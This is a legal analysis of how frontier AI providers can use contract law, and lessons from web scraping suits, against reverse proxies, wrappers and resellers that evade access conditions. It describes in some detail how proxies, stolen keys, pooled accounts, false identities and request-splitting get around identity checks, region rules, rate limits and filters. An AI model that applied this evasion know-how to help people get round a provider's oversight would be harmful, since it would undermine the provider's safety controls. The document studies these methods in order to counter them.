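# Legal tools for enforcing structured access to frontier models against wrappers and proxies

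## How wrappers and proxies get around the conditions on hosted models

The companies with the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep those models on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer opens an account, accepts the provider's terms, and sends requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the provider's. Each request from software carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. Policy researchers call this arrangement structured access. Customers use the model only through a service the provider controls and never receive a copy, so the provider decides who uses the model and on what conditions, and can withdraw access later.

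Many people reach hosted models through an intermediary. A wrapper is an app or service that passes its users' requests to another company's model and adds its own interface or instructions. A reverse proxy is a server that forwards many people's requests under credentials it holds, so the provider does not see who is asking. Many wrappers are lawful, licensed products, but some intermediaries exist to help people evade the provider's conditions. The provider can close the accounts these intermediaries use. It can also sue, but it has to rely on older bodies of law, such as contract, trade secret, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids unauthorized access to computers. Which law fits depends largely on how the intermediary got its access.

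### What the conditions are for

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file anyone can copy, and a tool people can use. A developer who publishes the file cannot take it back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards or pass copies to others. Withholding part of the information does little good. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users could either do nothing with it or replace the missing code and get full use of it. Shevlane proposes that developers keep the file and let people use the tool, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

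Shevlane described two groups of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, and others are procedures such as vetting customers, monitoring and capping their requests, and blocking people who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls keep a user from altering the model or building another like it, for instance by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A user who could do either could soon escape the use controls too. Shevlane did not discuss legal methods, except to say that developers could combine license terms with the technical controls. He also acknowledged that his leading example, OpenAI's GPT-3, had commercial as well as safety motives behind it. Defendants can be expected to press that point, since a judge may view a rule that protects the developer's prices differently from one that protects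 the public.

Providers have since added identity checks. OpenAI may ask for business records or proof of identity before an account can use certain models, according to OpenAI's *API organization verification*. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds these under the terms in Anthropic's *Identity verification*. Anthropic wrote that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it," according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

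Some conditions are geographic. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China, and in September 2025 it extended this restriction to any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including the company's overseas operations (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025).

Customers who pass these checks must still follow a usage policy. Automated filters screen what they send, and the provider keeps records it can search for patterns of abuse. The provider's last resort is revocation, the explicit withdrawal of permission by notice, ban or technical block. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025.

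### One request through a reverse proxy

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix a piece of code. If she had her own account, Anthropic would receive her API key and network address with the request, and could link both to the name, payment card and country on the account. Anthropic would refuse her an account, so she pays a proxy instead.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request travels through a proxy. The user's software sends the request to the proxy with a credential that the proxy operator issued. The proxy checks the credential, picks an account from the pool it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request to the provider. The provider runs the model and returns the answer to the proxy, which relays it to the user and records the usage for billing. The user's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, and a separate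 one runs from there to the provider. The proxy therefore holds the prompt and the answer in plain text during the exchange, and its operator can read, keep or change either.

Anthropic still receives the full text of the request, the key, the time, the volume of traffic and the proxy's network address. It does not know the programmer's name or country, or how many other people are using the same key, so it cannot apply the conditions that depend on knowing the user. Any identity check vetted whoever opened the account, the region rule was applied to the proxy's location, and she never accepted the usage policy. Limits on the number of requests become less effective because the operator can spread the traffic over many accounts.

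Filters remain more effective, because they act on the text of a request and the model still runs on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse or record any request that reaches it, so Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied the Chinese reseller market, goes too far in writing that the proxy operator controls the running of the model for people who use a proxy. She argues more convincingly that someone with a harmful project can divide it into innocent-looking pieces and send them through different accounts, which makes the pieces hard to connect even for a provider that searches its records for patterns across accounts. A ban applies only to the account, and Qian reports that the suppliers behind a proxy can set up a new one within hours.

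Nothing in this sequence of steps is unlawful in itself. Companies run gateways of the same design for their own staff, and Qian contrasts the Chinese proxies with aggregators such as OpenRouter, which offer many models through one connection under agreements with the providers. Shevlane's original scheme also allowed outside developers to build approved applications on a model. A lawful intermediary can restore much of the provider's ability to tell end users apart, which a proxy removes. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled label that stands for one end user without revealing who it is. For suspicious cybersecurity activity on certain models, OpenAI may suspend a whole organization that sends no identifiers, but only the user concerned if the organization sends them. Vercel's *AI Gateway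 Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that passes these labels on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Black-market and licensed services can therefore run nearly identical software, and the legal difference is whether the operator has the provider's permission and is honest with it.

Unofficial services can also harm buyers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 of these services, which it calls shadow APIs, and evaluated three. According to Qian, access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84% for the official service. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) later tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, seven of the ten cheap services behaved differently from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With samples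 that small, the difference could still be chance (p = 0.07). Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, than the official API did for identical requests.

Given these results, a test purchase from a reseller that advertises Claude does not prove that the reseller sent the request to Claude. To prove that, the provider also has to match the purchase to a request in its own records.

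### Five fact patterns

A court could treat the same intermediary quite differently depending on whose account it used and what the account holder promised. Most intermediaries use one of five arrangements.

1. A proxy running on stolen keys. The operator uses API keys, or session tokens (the digital passes that keep a person logged in), from someone else's paying account. The account holder never let the operator in and often learns of the intrusion from the bill. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, tells of a software architect who opened a bill for $25,000 and of an organization that ran up nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Microsoft sued a network of this kind over stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service.

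2. Paid accounts that people pool or share. The account is genuine and its holder pays for it, but other people use it too. Qian describes $200-a-month subscriptions that resellers carve up among several customers, which pays because a flat subscription costs far less than the same usage at the metered API price. There is a corporate version as well. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), the Chinese company Ant gave employees Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity.

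3. Accounts opened with false details. Here nobody steals an account. Somebody creates one under an invented or borrowed identity, with a false location or a fraudulent payment card, and the provider grants an access it would have refused had it known the truth.

4. A wrapper that drops the required usage policy. A developer signs up under its real name, pays, and builds an app, but does not hold its users to the rules that the provider requires it to pass on. Shevlane's example of an approved application was a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions; a developer who quietly opened it to any question at all would fall here. The provider knows exactly whom it is dealing with and does not know what that customer's customers are doing.

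5. A tool that a user runs with the user's own account. The user is a legitimate customer and installs a program, perhaps a coding assistant or a browser extension, that sends requests in the user's name in a way the provider forbids. No stranger gains access, and the quarrel is over the means.

Real networks combine these methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that proxy services use false identities, fake or stolen cards and stolen API keys all at once. A complaint against such a network has to separate the accounts by type, since a claim that works for the stolen keys may fail for a shared subscription on the same server. Qian found that account merchants, proxy operators and retail resellers are mostly separate businesses that never deal with one another directly, so the person who runs the server may have opened none of the accounts on it.

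### How large the traffic is

Most published figures come from Anthropic, and most concern distillation. Distillation is a standard technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some providers sell tools for it, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). Providers object when it is done without permission, through accounts they would not have granted.

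Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September, Anthropic had raised the Alibaba figure to over 151 million exchanges for May through July and named seven Chinese laboratories in all.

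| Source | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | not given | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| Freifeld, June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
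| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

The June numbers work out to about 26 exchanges a day per account, which one busy programmer could produce. At the peak of the September campaign, some 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each, which is much more conspicuous. These rates help explain why a provider may need months of records, and comparison across accounts, to tell whether the traffic comes from one laboratory or many unrelated users.

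All of these attributions are Anthropic's own. The company says it matched network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and, in some cases, observations from other firms, but no court has tested the matches. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips to China, and in its February statement it used the campaigns to argue for them. But Just Security, an online forum on security law and policy, reports that OpenAI and Google described similar extraction from their own models in the same month.

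Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo about distillation in April 2026, treat the proxy networks as an instrument of a few laboratories. Qian thinks the laboratories are only some of the customers of a much larger trade that also serves students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary developers. Anthropic's later findings partly support her view. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged from their users' sessions. Qian had heard from Chinese developers that proxies offered cheap access to attract users and mainly wanted to sell their logs, though she could not verify how common this was. The clearest case so far is MiniMax, which Anthropic says set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such logs.

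Evidence on the resale trade is patchier. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare on November 23, describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The number of tenants comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which relies on one occupant's claim that it was six out of roughly 30.

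Kirk, who directs threat intelligence at the identity company Okta, found discounts of 70% to 90% on official subscription prices, and one service whose misconfigured server exposed nearly 900 active users. One set of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers contained thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI services and dozens of valid API keys. At an AI video company that offered free trials, his team logged over 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 network addresses. Okta sells defenses against this sort of fraud, and none of its numbers measures the market as a whole. Kirk also observes that gray-market sites can look so professional that a customer may not realize the purchase violates the provider's terms, which will matter to anyone thinking of suing the buyers.

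### What a court decides, and at what stage

A provider that sues brings a civil case, in which it chooses whom to sue and on what claims. It can ask for money, an injunction (a court order telling the defendant to stop), or both. Only the government can bring a criminal case. A provider may report a proxy operator and hand over its own records, but a prosecutor decides whether to charge, and the possible penalties include prison. Some statutes, including the CFAA, allow both kinds of case. A civil plaintiff generally has to show that its version is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

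A plaintiff must prove every element of a legal claim. For breach of contract, the elements are roughly a binding agreement, the plaintiff's own performance, a breach by the defendant and resulting harm. A provider that can document the harm still loses if it cannot show that the defendant agreed to its terms.

Much of the law on wrappers and proxies comes from rulings made well before trial, which settle less than news reports tend to suggest. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so a provider that survives the motion has not yet proved anything. On a motion for a preliminary injunction, an early order that holds while the case goes on, the judge looks at evidence, but often in a hurry and before the parties have exchanged documents. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural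 Resources Defense Council*, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it and that the order serves the public interest. The ruling is partly a prediction, and the Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that a judge's findings at this stage do not bind the court at trial.

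Proxy operators abroad often have little reason to appear in court. If a defendant never answers, the court can treat the complaint's factual allegations, except the amount of damages, as admitted and enter a default judgment. The provider gets an enforceable order, but no opponent has tested its legal theory, and other judges give such a ruling little weight. Even a fully argued federal appeals decision binds only the trial courts in its own circuit. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's home state of California, may therefore read a statute differently from the Fourth, which covers Virginia.

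## Writing terms that bind the account holder and the wrapper

Breach of contract is usually a provider's first claim, because the provider wrote the terms and can point to the one the defendant broke. It is harder to show that the defendant agreed to them. A contract binds the people who accepted it, and a proxy can place several people who did not accept it between them and the model.

### What the providers' terms forbid

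Providers publish different terms for individuals and businesses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern API keys, while its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern the Claude apps and subscriptions. OpenAI has a services agreement for businesses and developers, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) supplement Google's general API terms (2021), which have not been revised since.

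| Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI (business terms of May 2025, except region) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing credentials | Individuals may not share a login or key; businesses answer for all activity on their account | No sharing of logins between users; no buying, selling or transferring API keys | Customers must keep credentials confidential |
| Resale | None without Anthropic's express approval | No reselling or leasing of access to an account | No sublicensing, and no product that works much like the API itself |
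| Region | Customers and their users must follow the Supported Regions Policy | Individuals may not use the service in US-embargoed countries | Customers may use the service, and offer it to users, only in available regions |
| Training rival models | No training of competing models | No use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions | No developing of competing models and no extracting or replicating the model |
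| End users | Users may use the service only in line with the usage policy | Customers may not permit end users to break the rules | Customers must require end users to comply |

A newer version of OpenAI's business terms took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The copy OpenAI supplies for US government buyers has the same bans on selling keys and building competing models.

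The resale clauses have to allow wrappers, since all three companies earn money from them. Anthropic lets customers use Claude "to power products and services" for their own users, but its terms do not define where a product ends and resale begins. If a proxy added a login page and a price list, Anthropic would have to argue that these additions do not make it a product. Google's wording is more useful against proxies because it bars customers from building something that "functions substantially the same as the APIs" and offering it to others, which describes an ordinary reverse proxy almost exactly.

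Anthropic's ban also has a drafting problem, because it lists resale as an example of accessing the service "to build a competing product or service." A reseller could argue that resale breaks the rule only when it competes with Anthropic, though a court would probably find that selling Claude to people who might have bought it from Anthropic is competition. Courts often resolve such doubt against whoever wrote the contract, but Anthropic's terms provide that neither side counts as the drafter. An archived, undated version of the terms has the same restriction but doesn't mention resale. Since changes to the terms do not apply retroactively, Anthropic's lawyer would have to match each sale to the version then in force.

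Providers differ more than the table suggests in how they require customers to pass usage rules on to end users. Google requires its customers to make their users comply, so a wrapper that imposes no rules is in breach even if no user misbehaves. OpenAI's customer promises not to "permit" a violation. A wrapper might argue that it cannot permit what it never knew about, but another clause makes the customer responsible for everything that people do through its application. Anthropic makes compliance a condition of use for "Customer and its Users." That probably means a breach occurs when a user breaks the policy, and Anthropic would need to find that user's requests.

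Region rules also vary by provider. Anthropic and Google put theirs in the contract and extend them to the customer's users. OpenAI's consumer terms name only embargoed countries, and its list of supported countries is on a separate page. That list can still bind users because they agree to follow OpenAI's other policies and documentation, but a lawyer would prefer to have the rule in the main text.

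Contract matters especially for distillation because Anthropic and OpenAI both assign to the customer whatever rights they hold in the model's outputs. That leaves them relying mainly on the customer's promise not to use the outputs to train a competitor. The promise does not bind others who later acquire the text, so SenseTime made no promise to Anthropic by buying transcripts that intermediaries had logged.

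### When online terms become a contract

All three companies choose California law for most of their customers, so the Ninth Circuit's decisions on how that state's contract law applies to websites carry special weight. The court classifies online agreements by how the user supposedly accepts them. In a clickwrap agreement, the user ticks a box or clicks a button marked "I agree," and courts routinely enforce these agreements. A scrollwrap agreement is even stronger because the user must first scroll through the terms. In a browsewrap agreement, the site merely posts its terms and treats use of the site as acceptance, and courts consistently refuse to enforce these. Most disputes concern sign-in wrap, where the site links to its terms near a button and tells users that continuing means agreeing.

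The current test comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The defendants' websites used large, colorful graphics to prompt visitors to click "continue" (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Clarifies When Online Arbitration Agreements Are Unenforceable*, 2022) and mentioned the terms in a line of tiny gray type. When visitors sued over marketing calls, the companies tried to send the case to arbitration under those terms, and the court refused. Unless a company can prove that the user actually knew of the terms, it must show that the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the user took some action that unambiguously showed agreement. A click counts only if the site told the user that clicking would mean agreeing.

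The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) shows how strictly judges can apply this. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes and passed through three screens that linked to the terms. On one, the notice sat below a Facebook sign-up option that she had no reason to read. Another stated that "signing up" meant agreeing, but its only button was labeled "Continue." The checkout page had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labeled "Redeem now," without connecting the two. The majority held that no contract had formed, and that the three faulty notices together were still not adequate notice. Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought that anyone who had seen three notices and clicked three times had agreed. He warned that the ruling would drive websites to clickwrap and scrollwrap.

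Later cases have gone both ways. In *Godun v. JustAnswer*, decided in April 2025, the Ninth Circuit (2025) again refused to enforce a company's terms, and Judge Nelson wrote separately that the court's demand for unambiguous assent was a mistake. In *Ortiz v. University Credit Union*, the Ninth Circuit applied the same test and upheld the terms. The Fourth Circuit also upheld terms on a streaming service's sign-up page in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, one of the rulings compared in IP & Media Law Updates' *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives* (2025). ClassPass itself won in April 2026, when a California trial judge held that similar screens from 2019 and 2023 bound another customer. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes the different outcome to tiny differences in wording and layout, criticizes the judge for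 citing no evidence about what consumers notice, and recommends clickwrap.

In all of these disputes, a company tried to hold a customer to an arbitration clause. A provider suing a reseller for breach would also have to prove that the contract exists, as any party relying on one must, but it would usually have a stronger argument. A reseller is a business that has studied the service, and is unlikely to persuade a judge that it overlooked the terms.

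An API key helps show that a developer agreed to the terms. A developer has to register to get one, and the Ninth Circuit treats a full registration process as a sign that the user expects a continuing relationship with terms attached. ClassPass's argument was weaker because Chabolla never created a username or password. The key also lets the provider connect traffic in its logs to a record that someone accepted a particular version of the terms on a particular day.

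But the key alone does not prove agreement. Software that sends a request with a key never displays a sign-up screen, and its user may have bought or stolen the key. Providers try to address this with fallback clauses. Anthropic's commercial terms take effect when the customer first consents or first accesses the service, whichever is earlier. Google's general terms treat using the API as agreement, and OpenAI's business agreement treats use of the services as one way of accepting it. Against somebody who never saw the sign-up page, these clauses are little easier to enforce than browsewrap.

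The provider's stronger argument there is actual knowledge. An operator who runs hundreds of accounts, or who has already received a ban notice, can hardly deny knowing that the service has rules. The Second Circuit accepted similar reasoning in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004). Verio queried Register.com's database every day and saw the terms each time, though only after the data had arrived. The court held that Verio could not keep taking the data while claiming not to be bound by the terms.

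In bulk sign-ups, a script may have ticked the box accepting the terms. California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows a contract to form through an automated program even if no person reviewed the terms, so the operator who ran the script should be bound. Using a false name does not release a person from the contract, although the provider has to find that person.

A provider should therefore require customers to tick a box accepting its terms before it issues a key, ask again when the terms change, and archive every version of the sign-up screens. The judges in *Chabolla* could work from sample images, which ClassPass's marketing director described as substantially the same as what the customer had seen, because both sides accepted them. A proxy operator might dispute such images.

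### Reaching people who agreed to nothing

Even if Anthropic can prove all this against whoever opened the account that served the programmer in Shanghai, it has no contract with her, because she dealt only with the proxy. Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract privity, and a person without it generally cannot sue or be sued on the contract. A provider has three main ways around this problem.

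The simplest term is the pass-through clause, which makes the account holder responsible for its users. It works well enough against a wrapper with a real name and assets, because the provider can sue the wrapper for what its users did. Anthropic and Google also make business customers pay for certain third-party claims over a user's misuse. But the clause does not create a contract between the provider and the user. An operator who is already breaking the ban on resale has no reason to obey the clause about end users, and a wrapper that writes the rules into its own terms may present them on a screen that fails the *Berman* test.

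If a wrapper has properly bound its users, the provider might be able to enforce the wrapper's contract as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the contract was meant to benefit. Under the California Supreme Court's test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. A proxy that sells access in defiance of Anthropic does not contract with its users to benefit Anthropic. Even an honest wrapper may lack that purpose, because it may have copied the usage rules only to protect its own account.

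Careful drafting can improve those odds. Apple requires app developers to name it as a third-party beneficiary of their license agreements with users, with a right to enforce them. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no similar requirement. The disclaimer of third-party beneficiary rights in Google's general terms applies to Google's contract with the developer. It keeps end users from suing Google under that contract, but would not prevent a developer from giving Google rights under another one.

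The remaining route is a claim for interference with contract, a tort that targets an outsider who causes someone else's breach. In California the plaintiff must prove a valid contract with another person, the defendant's knowledge of it, intentional acts designed to induce a breach or disruption, an actual breach or disruption, and resulting damage. The claim suits the divided market that Qian described, in which the proxy operator often buys accounts from a separate merchant. An operator that pays subscribers for their logins, knowing that the terms forbid sharing, induces a breach even if it never accepted those terms.

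A claim for interference with contract can fail in several ways. A thief who takes a key has not persuaded the account holder to break the contract, although the provider could argue that the theft disrupted it. An operator who opened the accounts itself is a party to the contracts, and California does not allow this claim against a party. Retail buyers may not know that any terms exist. Under *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), someone who interferes with a contract that can be ended at will is liable only for conduct that is wrongful in some other way, such as fraud or breaking a statute, and Anthropic's customers may end their contracts at any time. Anthropic could reply that the operator caused a breach while the contract was running rather than persuading a customer to leave, but a cautious lawyer would plead the fraud or theft as well.

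### Suspension as the everyday remedy

Most enforcement never raises these questions, because the provider cuts off the account. Anthropic may suspend a business customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is violating the usage rules, and promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. Google may suspend without notice on a similar belief. OpenAI's business agreement is somewhat gentler, since OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend an end user who breaks the rules, and it acts itself if the customer does not. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* forbid any sale or transfer of prepaid credits, and OpenAI may cancel the credits and close the account of anyone who tries.

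Suspending an account has considerable advantages over litigation, because the provider does not have to prove its case first and the customer must decide whether to object. A damages claim under Anthropic's commercial terms has to go through 45 days of informal negotiation and then arbitration, and the terms cap most damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Anthropic can still ask for an injunction, as can OpenAI under a similar exception for unauthorized use in its consumer terms. By sending a ban notice, the provider also tells the recipient plainly that permission has ended, which makes any later claim of ignorance much weaker.

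Anthropic's best-known suspensions have involved legitimate businesses and paying subscribers as well as black-market sellers. In June 2025, after news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a coding app that offered several companies' models, Anthropic cut off most of the app's direct Claude capacity. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, objected that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that his company had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that computing capacity was short. Anthropic did not justify the decision by citing a breach of its rules, so the case shows that a wrapper can lose access for its provider's commercial reasons even if it follows the terms. Claude returned to the app after another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf that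 July.

On August 1, 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The dispute exposes a weakness in the clause about competing products, since comparing a rival's model with one's own is both ordinary research and a step in building a competitor. No court had to decide which description fit OpenAI's use.

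The third dispute concerned subscribers. Some coding tools, including the open-source OpenCode, let people log in with a Claude subscription and sent requests that appeared to come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. Anthropic blocked these tools on January 9, 2026, saying that they produced unusual traffic and omitted diagnostic data it needed to investigate problems. Money was also at stake, because subscription and metered API prices differed. Developers complained that they were paying for the usage either way and should be free to choose the program. In April, Anthropic began charging for use through third-party tools separately from the subscription.

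*Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a post on the developer blog Invidious Musings, describes the result that July. Pi, another coding tool, still accepted a Claude login but warned that Anthropic would bill the usage by the token, outside the plan's limits. The blogger preferred OpenCode's interface, and objected that subscribers had no fallback when Anthropic's servers failed, because other cloud companies sold Claude only at metered prices. These are fair complaints about the product but hardly a legal defense. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid access "through automated or non-human means" except with an API key or explicit permission. A subscriber's best argument would be that a person typing instructions into OpenCode is no more automated than the same person typing them into Claude Code.

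Suspension has been less effective against customers who can come back under another name. Ant used Singapore accounts to get around Anthropic's ban, and The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that, according to sources who spoke to the *Financial Times*, various Chinese firms had reached Claude Code "through workarounds." Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists the alleged routes as overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud, virtual private networks and other account tricks, and names ByteDance along with Ant. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts around the world. When a customer buys through a cloud company, the provider's lawyer also has to check whose terms the customer accepted.

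### How contract fits the five patterns

Contracts help least against stolen keys, because the provider's agreement is with the victim and its clauses mostly work against that person. Anthropic's business customers are responsible for the fees their accounts incur, and Google's customers promise to keep their credentials confidential. A provider that enforced these terms could collect from the architect with the $25,000 bill but would have no contract claim against the thief.

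When accounts are shared or pooled, the terms are much easier to enforce, at least against the subscriber. A subscriber who rents out a login breaks an express promise under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's consumer terms, and the operator who recruited that subscriber is the natural target for an interference claim. The people who bought a share of the account are usually out of reach. Whether companies in a corporate group may share an account depends on the provider. OpenAI's business agreement lets a customer's affiliates use its account and makes the customer liable for them, so a subsidiary in Singapore that shares with its parent might be within its rights unless another rule forbids it. Anthropic's region policy would exclude the same subsidiary from the start because of who owns it.

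Providers' terms on false account details are clear. OpenAI requires accurate account information, Google forbids customers to "misrepresent or mask" their identity, and Anthropic's business customers must cooperate with identity checks. The difficulty is proving who agreed to the terms. A provider that identifies the person can sue for breach or treat the contract as void for fraud. It should be careful about voiding the contract, because that would also undo the ban on training competing models.

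These terms work best against a wrapper that drops the required usage policy. The operator registered under its own name, probably ticked the box accepting the terms, and has a business to lose. The provider will seldom need to sue, because a credible threat of suspension gives the operator a strong reason to restore the policy. The provider does need evidence of what users were doing, though under Google's terms it need only show that the wrapper never required them to comply.

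The contract also covers tools that run on a user's own account, but the provider's claim is then against its own paying customer, often over a few dollars of usage. The toolmaker is a more attractive defendant, but it may not have accepted the provider's terms if it wrote and tested the software without an account. Most toolmakers will have had an account, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to help others build competing products, resell the service or reverse engineer it. Those terms do not forbid helping subscribers use a different program, so Anthropic would probably have to sue the maker of a coding tool for interference with contract, or block the tool, as it did in January.

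## Where contract claims fail: lessons from web scraping suits

A provider can prove that a defendant accepted its terms and still lose its contract claim. Most recent rulings on this problem come from suits over web scraping, the use of software to copy data from websites in bulk. Scrapers resemble distillers, since both collect what a service sends to its ordinary users and use it in ways the operator objects to. The main difference is that scraping suits usually concern pages anyone can open, while hosted models usually require an account.

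### Terms that did not reach the scraper

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells data scraped from sites such as Facebook and Amazon. It also sells scraping tools and access to proxy servers that hide who is making a request. Meta sued it in January 2023 for breaking the terms of Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data admitted that it had kept accounts on both for advertising until December 2022, and that Meta's terms bound it during that time. It said it had never used the accounts to scrape.

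In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. Meta pointed to a dataset of 615 million Instagram records on sale for $860,000 and to tools that got past CAPTCHAs. Neither proved that Bright Data had logged in, because the records could have come from public profiles. The case therefore depended on whether Meta's terms covered logged-out scraping. The terms governed "your use" of Facebook, which Chen read as what account holders do while logged in. Facebook's 2009 terms had bound everyone who accessed the site, registered or not, and Meta's later removal of that clause weakened its case. Chen resolved the remaining doubt against Meta because it had written a standard contract that its users could not negotiate.

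Meta also relied on a survival clause, which kept some of its rules in force after an account closed. Chen refused to read it as a lifetime ban on scraping. On Meta's reading, a person who opened an account and deleted it minutes later could never scrape again, while everyone else remained free to do so. As Bright Data conceded, the clause could still apply to someone who collected data in breach of the terms, closed the account and then sold the data.

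The distinction between logged-in and logged-out access does little to help a proxy operator, because every API request carries a key. It can matter for chat pages such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to people without accounts in 2024. The survival ruling matters more. If Anthropic closed a laboratory's accounts and the laboratory then trained a model on answers it had saved, a well-drafted survival clause should cover the training. If the laboratory came back through somebody else's account, Anthropic might have to show that a new contract had formed.

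A provider arguing that its terms bind a proxy without an account would have some support in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), a suit over scraping from the social network X. Judge William Alsup held that Bright Data remained bound even if it had closed its accounts, because it knew X's terms and kept scraping, which he treated as acceptance. The ruling is compatible with Meta's loss in *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data*, decided by the same court, because X's terms claimed to bind people who merely viewed the site and Meta's did not. A provider should write its terms to cover access by any route, including another person's account, and should do so before a dispute arises. X added a ban on helping others break its terms only after it had sued, and Alsup declined to consider it.

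### LinkedIn's partial win

hiQ Labs sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave, using data scraped from public LinkedIn profiles. Its case is best known for a Ninth Circuit ruling that scraping public pages probably does not violate the CFAA, but on the contract hiQ did badly. According to *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), again by Judge Chen, hiQ had known since at least 2015 that LinkedIn prohibited scraping, and had accepted LinkedIn's agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions. It also hired contractors, known as turkers, to log in and check people's identities by hand. When LinkedIn restricted the turkers' accounts, hiQ told them to open fake ones.

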